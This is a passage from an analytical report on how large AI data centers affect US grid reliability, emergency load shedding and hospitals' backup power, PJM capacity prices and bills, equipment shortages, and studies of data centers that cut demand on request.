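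*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program eliminated the training pulses on a cluster spread across a region. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the program worked at the scale where the pulses matter.

The second remedy is built into Nvidia's GB200 chips. The operator sets how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum power level while the job is running, and how long the chip stays at that level after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested this on real chips with an artificial load and a minimum of 65% of rated power. They then used the readings from the H100 job to simulate a 90% minimum, which raised energy use by 10.5%. A job that averages 100 MW would draw another 10.5 MW, making the supply problem slightly worse.

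It also can't meet the strictest utilities' limits. The minimum can't go above 90% of rated power, and brief peaks still reach at least 110%, so power can vary by 20% of the rating. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the data center would need additional measures.

The third remedy is to put batteries in the server racks. The batteries charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute, which wastes little energy and can lower the site's peak. Choukse and colleagues tested this remedy only in simulation. They found that the batteries would have to be very large to cover the start and end of a job, when power rises or falls by the full amount and stays there. They therefore recommend batteries for the repeated swings and chip-level or software controls for the start and end. *EasyRider* takes a similar approach, with a rack power supply that spreads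 an abrupt change over 30 seconds or more.

Each of these remedies uses extra energy, slows training or requires more equipment, and most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid. Training companies therefore have little reason to adopt them unless the utility requires them as a condition of connecting. Some utilities limit how fast a customer's power use may change, but the limits vary from place to place. PJM plans to develop such requirements later.

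### NERC's two alerts

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) describes three levels of alert. A Level 1 alert needs no response. A Level 2 alert recommends particular steps. A Level 3 alert, which NERC's board must approve, lists steps that NERC considers essential.

NERC issued a Level 2 alert on large loads in September 2025 and published a summary of utilities' answers in March 2026. Many utilities had no specific procedures for modeling, testing or operating large loads, and many had no process for coordinating the settings that disconnect a data center with those that protect the grid. According to slides from EPRI, some were waiting for their regional grid operator to act. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in part of the central United States and Canada, notes in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that utilities had recorded little about how large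 loads behave during disturbances.

These gaps help explain why the losses in Virginia came as a surprise. NERC (2026) acknowledged that existing planning studies had not predicted them.

The Level 3 alert followed on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven actions:

1. Planners should collect detailed data on each site, including its backup-power settings, how fast its load can change, and whether it will do training, inference or other work.
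2. Planners should study how much more of this load each area can take, and which faults could make many sites drop out together.
3. Planners should require a new review when a site grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
4. Transmission owners should test new sites, if possible with the computers running and the voltage 10% above and below normal.
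5. Planners and transmission owners should fix weaknesses on the grid side so that routine faults don't cut off data centers, and should help data centers improve their ride-through.
6. Transmission owners should install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Control rooms should set up direct communication with data centers and give them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

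The alert states that these actions are not mandatory and that utilities face no penalties for ignoring them. Utilities only had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, although NERC's July update said they "must implement" the actions.

The fifth action also has a large gap because its formal goal excludes load that customers disconnect themselves. All 1,500 MW lost in 2024 was load of this kind. Under the alert, transmission owners are asked to work with data centers on such losses "where possible" and within the limits of their equipment.

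Utilities had until August 3, twelve days after the July 22 event, to answer 33 questions about the actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC must combine the answers into an anonymous report for FERC. The answers can show how many utilities now collect settings and test new sites. They are less informative about whether data centers have changed any settings, because data centers did not receive the alert.

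### Registration and the first standards

NERC can enforce its standards only against organizations on its register, and data centers have not been on it. In April 2026 NERC proposed to register sites that draw 20 MW or more, connect at 60,000 volts or above and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment. POWER Magazine pointed out that the proposal would include many sites whose owners assumed the rules were meant only for the largest technology companies.

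After a round of comments, NERC (2026) posted a revised proposal in August with separate roles for a site's owner and its operator. The registration threshold was now 50 MW at 100,000 volts, according to *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation for ERCOT (Meier, 2026). The higher threshold spares smaller companies the paperwork, but it does not account for the combined effect of smaller sites. A fault affects every site in the area, so ten neighboring sites of 40 MW can remove as much load as one site of 400 MW, and none of the ten would have to register.

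On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for these sites by the end of the year. NERC had already planned to do so, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable gave. The drafts that Meier describes divide the work into three parts:

- CLO-001 covers studies and models. Utilities must study each new site, and owners must supply data on when the site disconnects and how it recovers, with updates at least every 13 months.
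- CLO-002 covers daily operation. Data centers must give control rooms the information they need and follow their operating instructions.
- CLO-003 covers recorders and the coordination of protective settings.

These standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). Patel reported that NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November. Texas RE (2026) had earlier estimated that FERC would approve them in the first quarter of 2027.

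The drafts turn much of the Level 3 alert into binding rules, but they don't require a data center to stay connected through a voltage dip. NERC left that for a second round of standards in 2027. It began with procedures because it could finish them in 2026, whereas the technical limits were still changing and might need to differ by region. As a result, the first standards will help engineers predict the next large loss of load more than they will prevent it.

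### Rules that require data centers to stay connected

Texas's utility commission approved ERCOT's ride-through rule, known as NOGRR282, on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. The rule sets the changes in voltage and frequency that large computational loads must tolerate. It also governs how they return to normal power use, so that they don't all come back too quickly. Texas RE reports that a draft paper from NERC's working group recommends the rule as a baseline for the continent, with local changes where studies support them.

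PJM filed its own proposal with FERC on November 16. The rules would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more from January 16, 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before they could connect and operate, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July 22 event if data centers had been following them.

Existing data centers caused the recorded disturbances, so it is important for a rule to cover them. A rule for new sites alone would leave 10 GW of data centers in PJM with their present settings. PJM forecasts up to another 30 GW of data centers by 2030.

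The power electronics in wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019, and mandatory standards came later. That history suggests voluntary guidance will not be enough for data centers either. The comparison is imperfect because a solar farm loses sales when it disconnects, while a data center that switches to backup power keeps serving its customers, and its operator may see nothing wrong.

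### What ride-through costs and who should pay

In the POWER Magazine article, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives a data center designer's view, which is his own and not the company's. Backup systems switch over early because switching to battery costs almost nothing, while a server rack losing power can be very expensive. Each building's settings made sense when the industry was small, but companies then copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their sites now disconnect together.

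Savalia says riding through disturbances has a real cost, but he gives no dollar figures. Owners would have to let disturbances reach further into the building, share their settings, install recorders and run tests with live computers. Some changes only require adjusting a setting, while others need new firmware from the manufacturer or a redesign that takes years. Some existing sites can't ride through at all with their current equipment.

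Under ERCOT's guidance, if an owner doesn't document how a site handles low voltage, planners should assume that the site disconnects when voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. In the 2024 event, voltage was far below 75% for at least twice that long, yet most of the sustained loss of load came only at the third dip. The default assumption would have been too pessimistic for those sites, and an owner with good test data could have shown this.

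Alan Cooper, chief executive of the battery company ON.energy, is more optimistic about the cost of regulation. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) argues that clear requirements can protect the grid without slowing construction, because the first sites built to the Texas rule are about to open. His company stands to gain from such rules, and a few sites that have yet to open are weak evidence for his claim. They also provide little evidence about the cost of changing older buildings.

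PJM's proposal makes each data center responsible for complying, so the owner would pay at first and could pass the cost on to the data center's customers. There is a good case for this, because owners choose the equipment and settings, and households would otherwise pay for grid equipment to protect against a risk they didn't create. But utilities control some of the cheapest remedies. Savalia asks them to publish their reclosing sequences, because data centers need them to coordinate their counters. He also wants data centers to be paid for reducing load at a grid operator's request, which is a separate service from staying connected during a fault.

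The timetable may be harder to settle than the cost. PJM would give sites already in operation until January 2028, but a redesign that takes several years could not meet that date. NERC's planned standard may allow more time, since its proposed scope includes staggered deadlines for sites that are already running or have signed connection agreements. Longer deadlines will prolong the grid's dependence on operators to absorb sudden losses of load.

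## Emergencies, bills and equipment: whether data centers compete with hospitals

A hospital could lose power in a shortage that data centers helped to cause, pay more for electricity because of their demand, or wait longer for the generators and transformers that both buy. Households face the same risks and have less protection in an emergency. The clearest effect so far is higher bills.

### What operators do before they cut off customers

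Grid operators try many other measures before a blackout. In the emergency manual that took effect on June 24, 2026, PJM (2026) lists its steps in their most likely order, which dispatchers can change if a shortage develops quickly. With the new step for backup generators, the sequence is roughly:

1. PJM recalls power it is exporting to other regions and declares the first of NERC's three levels of energy emergency.
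2. Customers with contracts to reduce their load do so, on 30 to 120 minutes' notice. PJM may declare Level 2 and ask the public to save power.
3. Power plants run above their normal maximum, and PJM buys emergency power from its members and from neighboring grids.
4. Data centers and other large customers switch to their backup generators within 15 minutes, if the Department of Energy has authorized PJM to order this.
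5. Utilities lower the voltage slightly, which reduces the power that some equipment draws.
6. Utilities cut off customers, usually in rotation. This is Level 3.

Lowering the voltage reduced PJM's load by only 0.7% in recent tests, which would be about 1,100 MW on a day when demand is 160 GW. Large computational loads in PJM draw about nine times that much, which is why grid operators are interested in the generators at those sites.

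### How a utility keeps a hospital connected

To shed load, a utility opens a breaker at a substation and disconnects a whole distribution circuit, often with a thousand or more customers on it. It usually can't single out one building. Utilities therefore identify in advance the circuits that serve hospitals, emergency call centers and other critical sites, and leave them out of rotating outages. Homes that share a circuit with a hospital also keep their power.

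NERC's emergency standard requires utilities to avoid cutting circuits the grid itself depends on, such as those supplying natural gas facilities. States and utilities largely decide which hospitals and water plants to protect.

The protection works well in a small shortage. Suppose a utility has 100 circuits with equal load and protects 40 of them. If it has to shed 10% of its load, it switches off 10 of the other 60 at a time, so each of the 60 is off for one hour in six. If it has to shed 50%, each unprotected circuit is off for five hours in six, and the rotation has practically ended. To shed more than 60%, the utility has to cut protected circuits too.

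Many large data centers connect directly to the transmission grid or have their own substation, so rotating outages that switch off distribution circuits in turn don't affect them. Unless the grid operator has a separate way to cut their load, homes can lose power while a data center keeps running. Texas and some other places have begun to write rules for cutting power to data centers first.

### The backup power hospitals must have

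Nearly all US hospitals treat Medicare patients, so they have to meet the safety rules of the federal agency that runs Medicare, which applies a code from the National Fire Protection Association. A hospital's generators have to power alarms, exit lighting, and critical areas such as operating rooms and intensive care within ten seconds of an outage. Other equipment, including some heating and ventilation, can start later. Staff test the generators every month and run them for four hours at least once every three years.

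The code covers essential functions, so a generator may not run the whole building. A hospital may have to do without air conditioning in some areas or postpone scans and routine surgery. Federal rules don't require a fixed number of days of fuel, but a hospital with fuel on site has to plan how it will keep its generators running, unless it evacuates. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, asks them to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they don't have to store that much fuel.

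Generators can also fail. In 2012, flooding from Hurricane Sandy disabled the backup power at NYU Langone hospital in New York, and staff evacuated about 300 patients. A half-hour rotating outage should be much less dangerous because it doesn't flood the building or stop fuel deliveries. An outage of several days, like the one in Texas in 2021, is more dangerous than a short one.

### Texas in February 2021

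Severe cold froze power plants, gas wells and pipelines across Texas while demand for heating rose sharply. Early on February 15, 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid fell to about 59.3 hertz. FERC and NERC's joint inquiry, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), found that the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, automatic relays could have disconnected many more power plants, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

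ERCOT stopped the fall by ordering utilities to cut off customers. At their peak, the cuts reached 20,000 MW, about a quarter of what Texans would otherwise have used. Many utilities then ran out of unprotected circuits among which to rotate the outages, so some neighborhoods had no power for days while others never lost it.

Critical-load lists kept many hospitals supplied with electricity, but hospitals also need water. St. David's South Austin Medical Center lost water pressure, then lost heat because its boiler needed water, and had to move some patients elsewhere. Across Texas, water plants lost power and pipes froze and burst, disrupting water service for more than 14 million people, about half the state's population.

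The lists also left out most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed, so those sites had no protection from load shedding. When utilities cut power to some of them, less gas reached the power plants, which deepened the power shortage and made the blackout worse. Texas has since tightened its rules on gas facilities and required water utilities to prepare for long outages.

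People who relied on medical devices at home had much weaker protection. Texans can register with their utility as critical care customers, but registration doesn't guarantee power and mainly entitles them to notices and some protection against disconnection for unpaid bills. A utility would soon run out of circuits to cut if it spared every circuit that serves a home with an oxygen machine.

The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm, or because an existing illness got worse. In its January 2026 emergency order for Texas, the Department of Energy quoted an account of people who died "in their homes, in their beds." Households without generators are therefore likely to suffer most in a severe shortage, whether or not data centers helped cause it.

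Data centers' generators could not have made up for the 20 GW cut in Texas in 2021. The large loads operating there in February 2026 had drawn at most 5.7 GW, less than a third of that amount. Switching them to backup power would also remove only the demand they had added to the grid.

### Whether data centers have caused a shortage

Official inquiries into the best-known recent blackouts found causes other than data centers. California cut off customers in August 2020 after extreme heat and poor planning for evening demand. In Texas, the main causes of the February 2021 blackouts were frozen equipment and a shortage of natural gas. Utilities in the Southeast cut power in December 2022 when plants failed in the cold and demand exceeded their forecasts.

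According to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), conditions during the evening peak on July 2, 2026 "nearly compelled" PJM to use data centers' backup generators. PJM's roughly 10,000 MW of large computational load would be about 6% of the peak it had forecast, which was about 162,860 MW. PJM would have had much more spare capacity without that load, though data centers have been in Virginia for decades, and utilities would probably have built fewer plants and closed more old ones if they hadn't been there.

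The emergency in May, by contrast, arose mainly because a heat wave arrived while power plants were closed for maintenance before the summer. PJM (2026) told the department that it expected 40,400 MW of generation to be unavailable on May 18, about four times the load of the data centers.

In its report on the 2027/2028 capacity auction, PJM attributed its shortage of reserves to a surge in data center load combined with supply-chain problems. Smaller reserves make a blackout more likely the next time plants fail in extreme weather, though investigators would probably still name the weather as the immediate cause.

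### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run in an emergency, even when this conflicts with environmental rules. In 2025 the Department of Energy used it to keep old plants open, starting with the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, whose owner had planned to close it that May. The department has renewed that order repeatedly, most recently through February 12, 2027. The department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) also includes orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Maryland, Indiana, Colorado, Washington and Florida.

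Keeping these plants open may prevent a blackout when electricity supply is tight, but it adds to customers' bills even when the plants aren't needed. Consumers Energy, which runs Campbell, put the net cost of keeping that plant available at about $80 million by the end of September 2025.

In 2026 the Department of Energy began authorizing the use of backup generators at data centers. The department issued the first such order, for Texas, on January 24 during Winter Storm Fern, two days after Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked grid operators to prepare for it (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid*, 2026). It announced similar orders for PJM and the utility Duke Energy on January 26 (Department of Energy, 2026).

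By mid-November the department had issued 13 of these orders, not counting extensions: seven for PJM, three for Duke, two for the Southwest Power Pool and one for Texas. PJM had permission on about 39 days, some of them in May and October, outside the usual peak seasons. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM expects more shortages outside extreme weather as demand outgrows supply. PJM has therefore begun issuing a new kind of warning up to five days before it expects supply to be tight.

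The orders put hospitals ahead of data centers. In PJM's June *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026) asked for authority to disconnect large loads, defined as sites that draw at least 50 MW, from the grid if necessary. He explained that using these sites' generators could help PJM avoid cutting off homes. The department exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants, gas facilities and similar sites, so hospitals don't have to use up their fuel to help the grid.

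Permission to use the generators doesn't mean anyone turned them on. The American Public Power Association reports that Florida used backup generation during unusually cold weather in February, but the Florida orders refer to backup units in the utilities' service areas and do not mention data centers.

The department estimates that the country has tens of gigawatts of backup generation. The grid would gain less, because most backup systems can supply only their own building. If a data center has 100 MW of generators but is drawing 60 MW, switching it to backup power frees 60 MW. Operators also need to stagger these switches to avoid a sudden drop in demand like the one in Virginia in July 2026.

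### Pollution from backup generators

Most of these generators burn diesel. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine soot, which harms the heart and lungs. Federal rules let emergency engines run for unlimited hours in an emergency but generally limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year. As a result, many owners can install engines without the most effective pollution controls.

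The federal limit for many large emergency engines is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. If 1,000 MW of data centers ran on such engines for four hours, they could emit:

1,000,000 kW × 4 hours × 6.4 g = 25.6 metric tons

Engines that meet the stricter standard for regular use would emit about 2.7 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. Many of the engines would run close together in places such as northern Virginia, and in summer they would run mainly on hot afternoons and evenings, when smog is often already bad.

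Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that Wright had played down the pollution, although the orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions. PJM asked the department to let the generators run regardless of federal, state or local environmental limits. The department's July order limited their use to the emergency and required operators to monitor and report on it as far as feasible.

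A few hours of diesel exhaust are probably less harmful than a blackout in a heat wave or a freeze. The case for running backup generators is weaker if emergencies become routine. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an advocacy group, points out that some states exempt these generators from certain requirements partly because they expect the generators to run rarely. It argues that those states should reconsider the exemptions.

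### What PJM's capacity auctions cost

Reserve shortages have already raised the price customers pay. The clearing prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and the shortfalls come from PJM. Each year begins in June.

| Year of delivery | Price per MW per day | Regional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | None |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | None |
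| 2026/2027 | $329.17, at the cap | None |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44, at the cap | About 6.6 GW |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00, at the cap | About 6.8 GW |

PJM (2025) announced the 2027/2028 auction result in December 2025. Its later report gives a shortfall of 6,517 MW, while FERC cites 6.6 GW. The difference is close to the 106.5 MW of load that customers had agreed to cut when prices rise, which PJM subtracts from the requirement in one calculation. These two auctions were the first in which the whole region fell short.

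At these prices, the annual cost of capacity rises from about $53,000 in 2024/2025 to about $593,000 in 2028/2029 for a hospital that needs 5 MW, and from about $21 to about $237 for a household that needs 2 kW. Many customers will see smaller increases because their utilities own plants or have long-term contracts. PJM notes that, for the same reason, the $16.4 billion total for the latest auction overstates what customers will pay.

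Joseph Bowring, head of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of that total, or 38%, to data centers. He also attributes to them $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

The monitor calculates what the auction would have cost without existing and forecast data centers, and attributes the difference to them. The amount can be large even if data centers are a small part of demand, because every buyer pays the higher price. Suppose other customers need 95,000 MW and would pay $100 per megawatt per day. Data centers add 5,000 MW and push the price to $300. The yearly total rises from $3.5 billion to $10.95 billion. Data centers pay about $0.55 billion of that, and the other customers pay $6.9 billion more than they would have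 without data centers.

The price caps limited this effect. The monitor estimated that they saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive. But caps don't add supply, and developers have less reason to build power plants if prices can't rise.

### How much of the increase is due to data centers

The monitor's figure is a reasonable estimate of how much cheaper the auctions would have been without data centers, but it doesn't show that they were the only cause. Prices would also have been lower if fewer old plants had closed or if new ones had connected faster. Several causes can each account for much of the same increase, so their shares can add up to more than 100%.

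Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the rebuilt model to clients and follows the data center industry closely. Their estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Bowring's, because extra demand from data centers raises the price even further if PJM buys too much capacity or gives existing plants too little credit.

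The auctions rely on forecasts that include data centers that may never open. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction. They warned that holding it as planned could cost consumers billions unnecessarily and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The advocates have a good case for keeping uncertain projects out of the auction that sets everyone's price, but PJM could then buy too little capacity if most of those projects do open.

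PJM has planned a separate purchase of about 6.8 GW to make up the latest shortfall. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reported that PJM delayed the purchase in September after FERC approved only part of the plan and questioned how PJM would divide the cost.

Capacity accounted for only about 16% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025, compared with 60% for energy and 22% for transmission, according to Utility Dive (2026). Total costs rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025. These shares and the growth rates in the same report imply that energy costs rose by about $14 billion and capacity costs by about $8 billion. Bowring says data centers raised energy costs too, but their share is harder to isolate because fuel prices and weather also affect energy costs.

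Household bills have risen by a smaller percentage than auction prices. PJM estimated that the 2026/2027 auction would raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to Energy Central. That estimate covers only the increase in the auction price from $269.92 to $329.17, which followed a much larger increase a year earlier. Boswall and colleagues say that bills in the region have risen by about 20% from all causes.

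Transmission lines may add further costs later. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order on large loads did not address who should pay for grid upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction.

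### When new load lowers rates

Growth in demand can also make electricity cheaper. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that average prices tended to rise less, or fall, in states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40% and the average price fell after adjusting for inflation.

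This is because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 TWh, so its fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 TWh a year. If the existing grid can serve it, the utility spreads the same $1 billion over 12 TWh, and the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents. It would stay at 10 cents if the added spending were $200 million a year.

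New load lowers rates when the grid has spare capacity, or when the data center pays for what the utility has to build. It raises rates when supply is tight and other customers share the cost. Capacity markets can make the increase larger, because scarcity raises the price paid to existing plants as well as new ones. By contrast, in states where utilities own their plants and charge regulated rates, a new data center leaves most of the cost of existing plants unchanged.

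The Berkeley Lab result and the monitor's estimate are compatible because the study ends in 2024, before customers in PJM began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. PJM had spare capacity for most of the study period but has since run short, so the earlier pattern is a poor guide to its next few years. The pattern may still hold for utilities with spare capacity in their plants and lines.

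Average prices can also be a poor guide to what households pay. Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes do because they are cheaper to serve. If a data center joins the grid at a low rate, the average across all customers falls even if every household's rate stays the same. Judging whether households gain requires looking at their own rates.

### Backup generators and distribution transformers

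Hospitals, utilities and data centers all need transformers, including the distribution transformers that lower the voltage for a street or a building. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research center, reported in *Major Drivers of Long-Term Distribution Transformer Demand* (2024) that utilities were waiting up to two years for distribution transformers, about four times as long as before 2022. Some reported paying four to nine times as much as three years earlier. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that US supply that year would fall short of demand by 10% for distribution transformers and 30% for the larger power transformers used at substations.

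The transformer shortage began before the AI boom, although data centers have made it harder to end. Factories lost workers and materials during the pandemic while homebuilding surged, and the United States has only one producer of the special steel that most transformer cores require. Utilities also need transformers to replace old ones and to keep in stock for storms.

Data centers add more directly to demand for larger transformers than for the small units that serve homes. A 300 MW site using transformers of about 2.5 MW each would need at least 120, plus spares, while a transformer on a residential street typically handles well under 0.1 MW. Data centers and buyers of small transformers still compete indirectly when manufacturers use the same steel, workers or factories for both sizes.

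Large hospitals and data centers compete more directly for backup generators, because both often buy diesel models rated at about 2 or 3 MW. The 300 MW site would need at least 120 generators of 2.5 MW for full backup. A hospital might need three, so one data center's order could equal those of 40 hospitals. A large technology company can also reserve a factory's output years ahead, which a hospital replacing a few old generators usually can't do.

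Late delivery of a new generator is unlikely to leave an existing hospital without backup power unless an old generator fails first, and hospitals can rent mobile units in the meantime. Late delivery matters more for new buildings. A hospital can't open a new wing to patients until its emergency power works, so the delay costs money and postpones care.

Manufacturers are expanding to meet the demand. In 2025 Caterpillar announced plans to double its capacity to build large engines by 2030, and Generac, best known for home generators, began selling large diesel units for data centers. Hospitals could eventually benefit from the added capacity, particularly if data center construction slows. Until then, hospitals that plan to replace their generators should probably order new ones well before the old ones wear out.

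## Studies and trials of data centers that reduce demand on request

A data center waiting for a new power line or plant may need it for only a few hours a year. Average demand across the main US grid areas is about 53% of the peak that utilities build for. A site that draws less power when demand is highest could therefore connect without raising the peak and, in principle, without new power plants.

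Much of the industry now wants faster grid connections for data centers that can adjust their demand. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) announces a coalition with this aim. Emerald AI is a startup that sells software to control data centers' power use. The coalition says the existing US grid could take roughly 100 GW of flexible load.

### The Duke University estimate

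The best-known estimate comes from a Duke University study published in February 2025. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that serve 95% of US peak load. They took the highest summer and winter demand in each area as the most its grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted anything above the limit as a cut:

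cut = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit

If existing demand plus the new load is below the limit, the cut is zero. If the limit is 100 GW, the new load is 10 GW and existing customers use 93 GW, the data centers must cut 3 GW. The researchers raised the new load until the average yearly cut reached a chosen share of the energy the new load would use at full power all year.

| Share of yearly energy cut | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
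|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A 0.25% cut in annual electricity use equals about 22 hours a year at full power. Spread over 85 hours, the cut averages about a quarter of the new load. However, the formula implies that the new load must drop to zero in the hour of record demand, because existing customers then use everything up to the limit.

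The largest omission in the study by Norris and colleagues is local transmission. A region can have plenty of power while the lines into one county are full. The study also leaves out the time plants take to start, and it acknowledges that the risk of shortages is moving away from the hours of highest demand as solar grows. It applies the summer limit to spring and fall, although many plants close for maintenance in those months. PJM's emergency in May 2026 shows how much those closures can matter.

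The researchers argue that their estimate could also be too low, because planners keep more capacity than the record peak requires. But that extra capacity covers breakdowns, and using it for data centers would raise everyone's risk of a shortage. The researchers warn against concluding from their study that the country can do without new power plants and power lines.

### What later models found

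Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) tested the idea in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, using a model that simulates power plants, batteries and data centers hour by hour in 16 US regions. They held the supply of plants and batteries at 2024 levels and used the model to place new data centers where they would need the fewest cuts. The yearly totals closely match the Duke results, but the cuts in the model are demanding.

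| New load | Share of yearly energy cut | Hours with some cut, average | Longest cut in any region | Regions needing a cut above 90% in some hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | Under 0.1% | 2 | 3 hours | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | Under 0.1% | 16 | 8 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 75 GW | 0.2% | 62 | 15 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 43 hours | 15 of 16 |
| 125 GW | 0.9% | 275 | 113 hours | 15 of 16 |
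| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 137 hours | 15 of 16 |

The location of new data centers makes the problem harder. EPRI expects about 49 GW of new data center load between 2024 and 2030. If developers build where they have announced projects, the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, would get about 13 GW, compared with less than 4 GW in the model. With no new power plants, the region's data centers would have to reduce demand during more than 550 hours a year.

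Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds because their model ignores transmission limits within regions, sudden plant failures and the weather of other years. That term is slightly too strong, because they also assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which makes the estimate too low wherever reserves exceeded the target. The missing transmission limits probably affect the estimate more than this assumption does.

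*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) used a real utility's transmission data, which the Duke study lacked. Google paid for the work and reviewed it before publication. The study modeled a 500 MW data center at each of six sites in PJM. Two sites had enough transmission. At the other four, transmission lines could deliver only 154 to 326 MW at all times, but they fell short of the data center's needs for just 7 to 35 hours a year. Generation shortages added about 32 hours. The study concluded that a data center that accepted these limits could reach full power three to five years sooner.

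Much of that gain comes from new supply rather than reduced demand. At one site, the cheapest plan included 202 MW of gas generators to meet the data center's share of PJM's capacity requirement, along with contracts for solar and wind. Making 20% of each new data center's load interruptible would avoid only 273 MW of the 2,170 MW of plants that the region would otherwise build per gigawatt of new load, and would save $78 million of $764 million in costs. Brancucci and colleagues also tested the sites one at a time, so a utility can't tell from their results whether all six could connect together.

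Savings are larger in longer-term models. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that data centers could delay or move half of their load and interrupt another fifth. In PJM, this flexibility lowered modeled power system costs by 0.8% in 2028 and 6% in 2038, when it avoided 44 GW of gas plants. In Korea, the saving in 2038 was 2.5%. A follow-up study at Duke by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing put the possible savings for US customers at up to $150 billion over a decade, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center that published the study, acknowledges that its scenarios are stylized.

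### Four ways to cut demand

Operators can pause training jobs and restart them from the last saved point. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) treats the work lost since that point as negligible, since such jobs often run for days or weeks and emergencies are rare. The main loss is the time the chips stand idle. Paused servers still draw power. If they draw 20% of their rating, as Berkeley Lab assumes, pausing every job cuts server power by at most 80%. To reach the cuts of more than 90% in Johnson and colleagues' model, an operator would have to shut servers down or power them from another source.

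Another method is to cap the chips' power, which slows them almost at once but keeps every job running. Colangelo and colleagues found that a cap close to a chip's normal power reduced its output only modestly, but that tighter caps reduced it much more. The early stage of training a model was more sensitive to caps than fine-tuning or inference. Power caps are therefore better suited to cutting demand by a quarter than by nine-tenths.

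A company with several data centers can move work to another region. User requests can move within minutes if the other site already runs the same model. Large training jobs are harder to move. Khanal and colleagues report that Meta spread roughly 30% of its training work across several regions during one month, but it shifted the jobs from day to day to balance the use of its chips. The other site must have idle chips, which are expensive to keep in reserve. It also needs spare power, which it may lack when a freeze or heat wave strains both regions at once.

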